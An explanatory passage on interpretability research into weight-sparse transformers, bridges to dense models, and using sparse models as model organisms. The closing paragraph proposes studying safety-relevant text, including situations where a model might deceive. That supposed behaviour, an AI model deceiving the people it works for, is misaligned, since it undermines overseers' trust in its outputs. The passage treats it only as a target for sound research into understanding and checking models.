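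### Does a readable model explain the models in use?

A clear circuit in a specially trained model doesn't show how an existing model does the same task. Gao and colleagues accept this limit and expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, which rules out training frontier models with sparse weights or using the method to fully interpret one.

One response is to make interpretable designs cheap enough for every developer to use. SoLU was designed with this aim, since a developer is unlikely to spend millions of dollars more on training to get the same performance. Bilinear layers cost close to what standard layers do, and the TinyLlama experiment suggests that developers might be able to convert an existing model instead of training one from scratch. But the converted model is a new model, and its layers may not work the way the original's did.

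Gao and colleagues connect a sparse model to a dense one with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. They train the sparse model and the bridges together. They also train for predictions that stay close to the dense model's when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. In a test with 4-layer models, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change to make "return True" look like "while True" raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

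These results show that the bridge finds directions that affect the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The sparse model is a substitute, like a transcoder, so the same question of mechanistic faithfulness applies, although matching the dense model before every layer limits how far the two can diverge.

Sparse models could also serve as model organisms, simple systems that researchers study to learn what to look for in complicated ones. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of them, with abilities up to GPT-3's. The bracket-counting circuit gives some reason to think this could work, because the long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, though the dense models could fail for a different reason. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* makes the more modest argument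 that researchers can use sparse models now to develop tools for interpreting weights. They could apply these tools to dense models once someone finds a suitable way to decompose the dense models' weights.

The last proposal is to explain only part of the model's behavior by training a bridged sparse model on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as requests the original model should refuse or situations where it might deceive. This would save compute, but nobody has yet shown that it works, and the explanation might fail on inputs outside that range.
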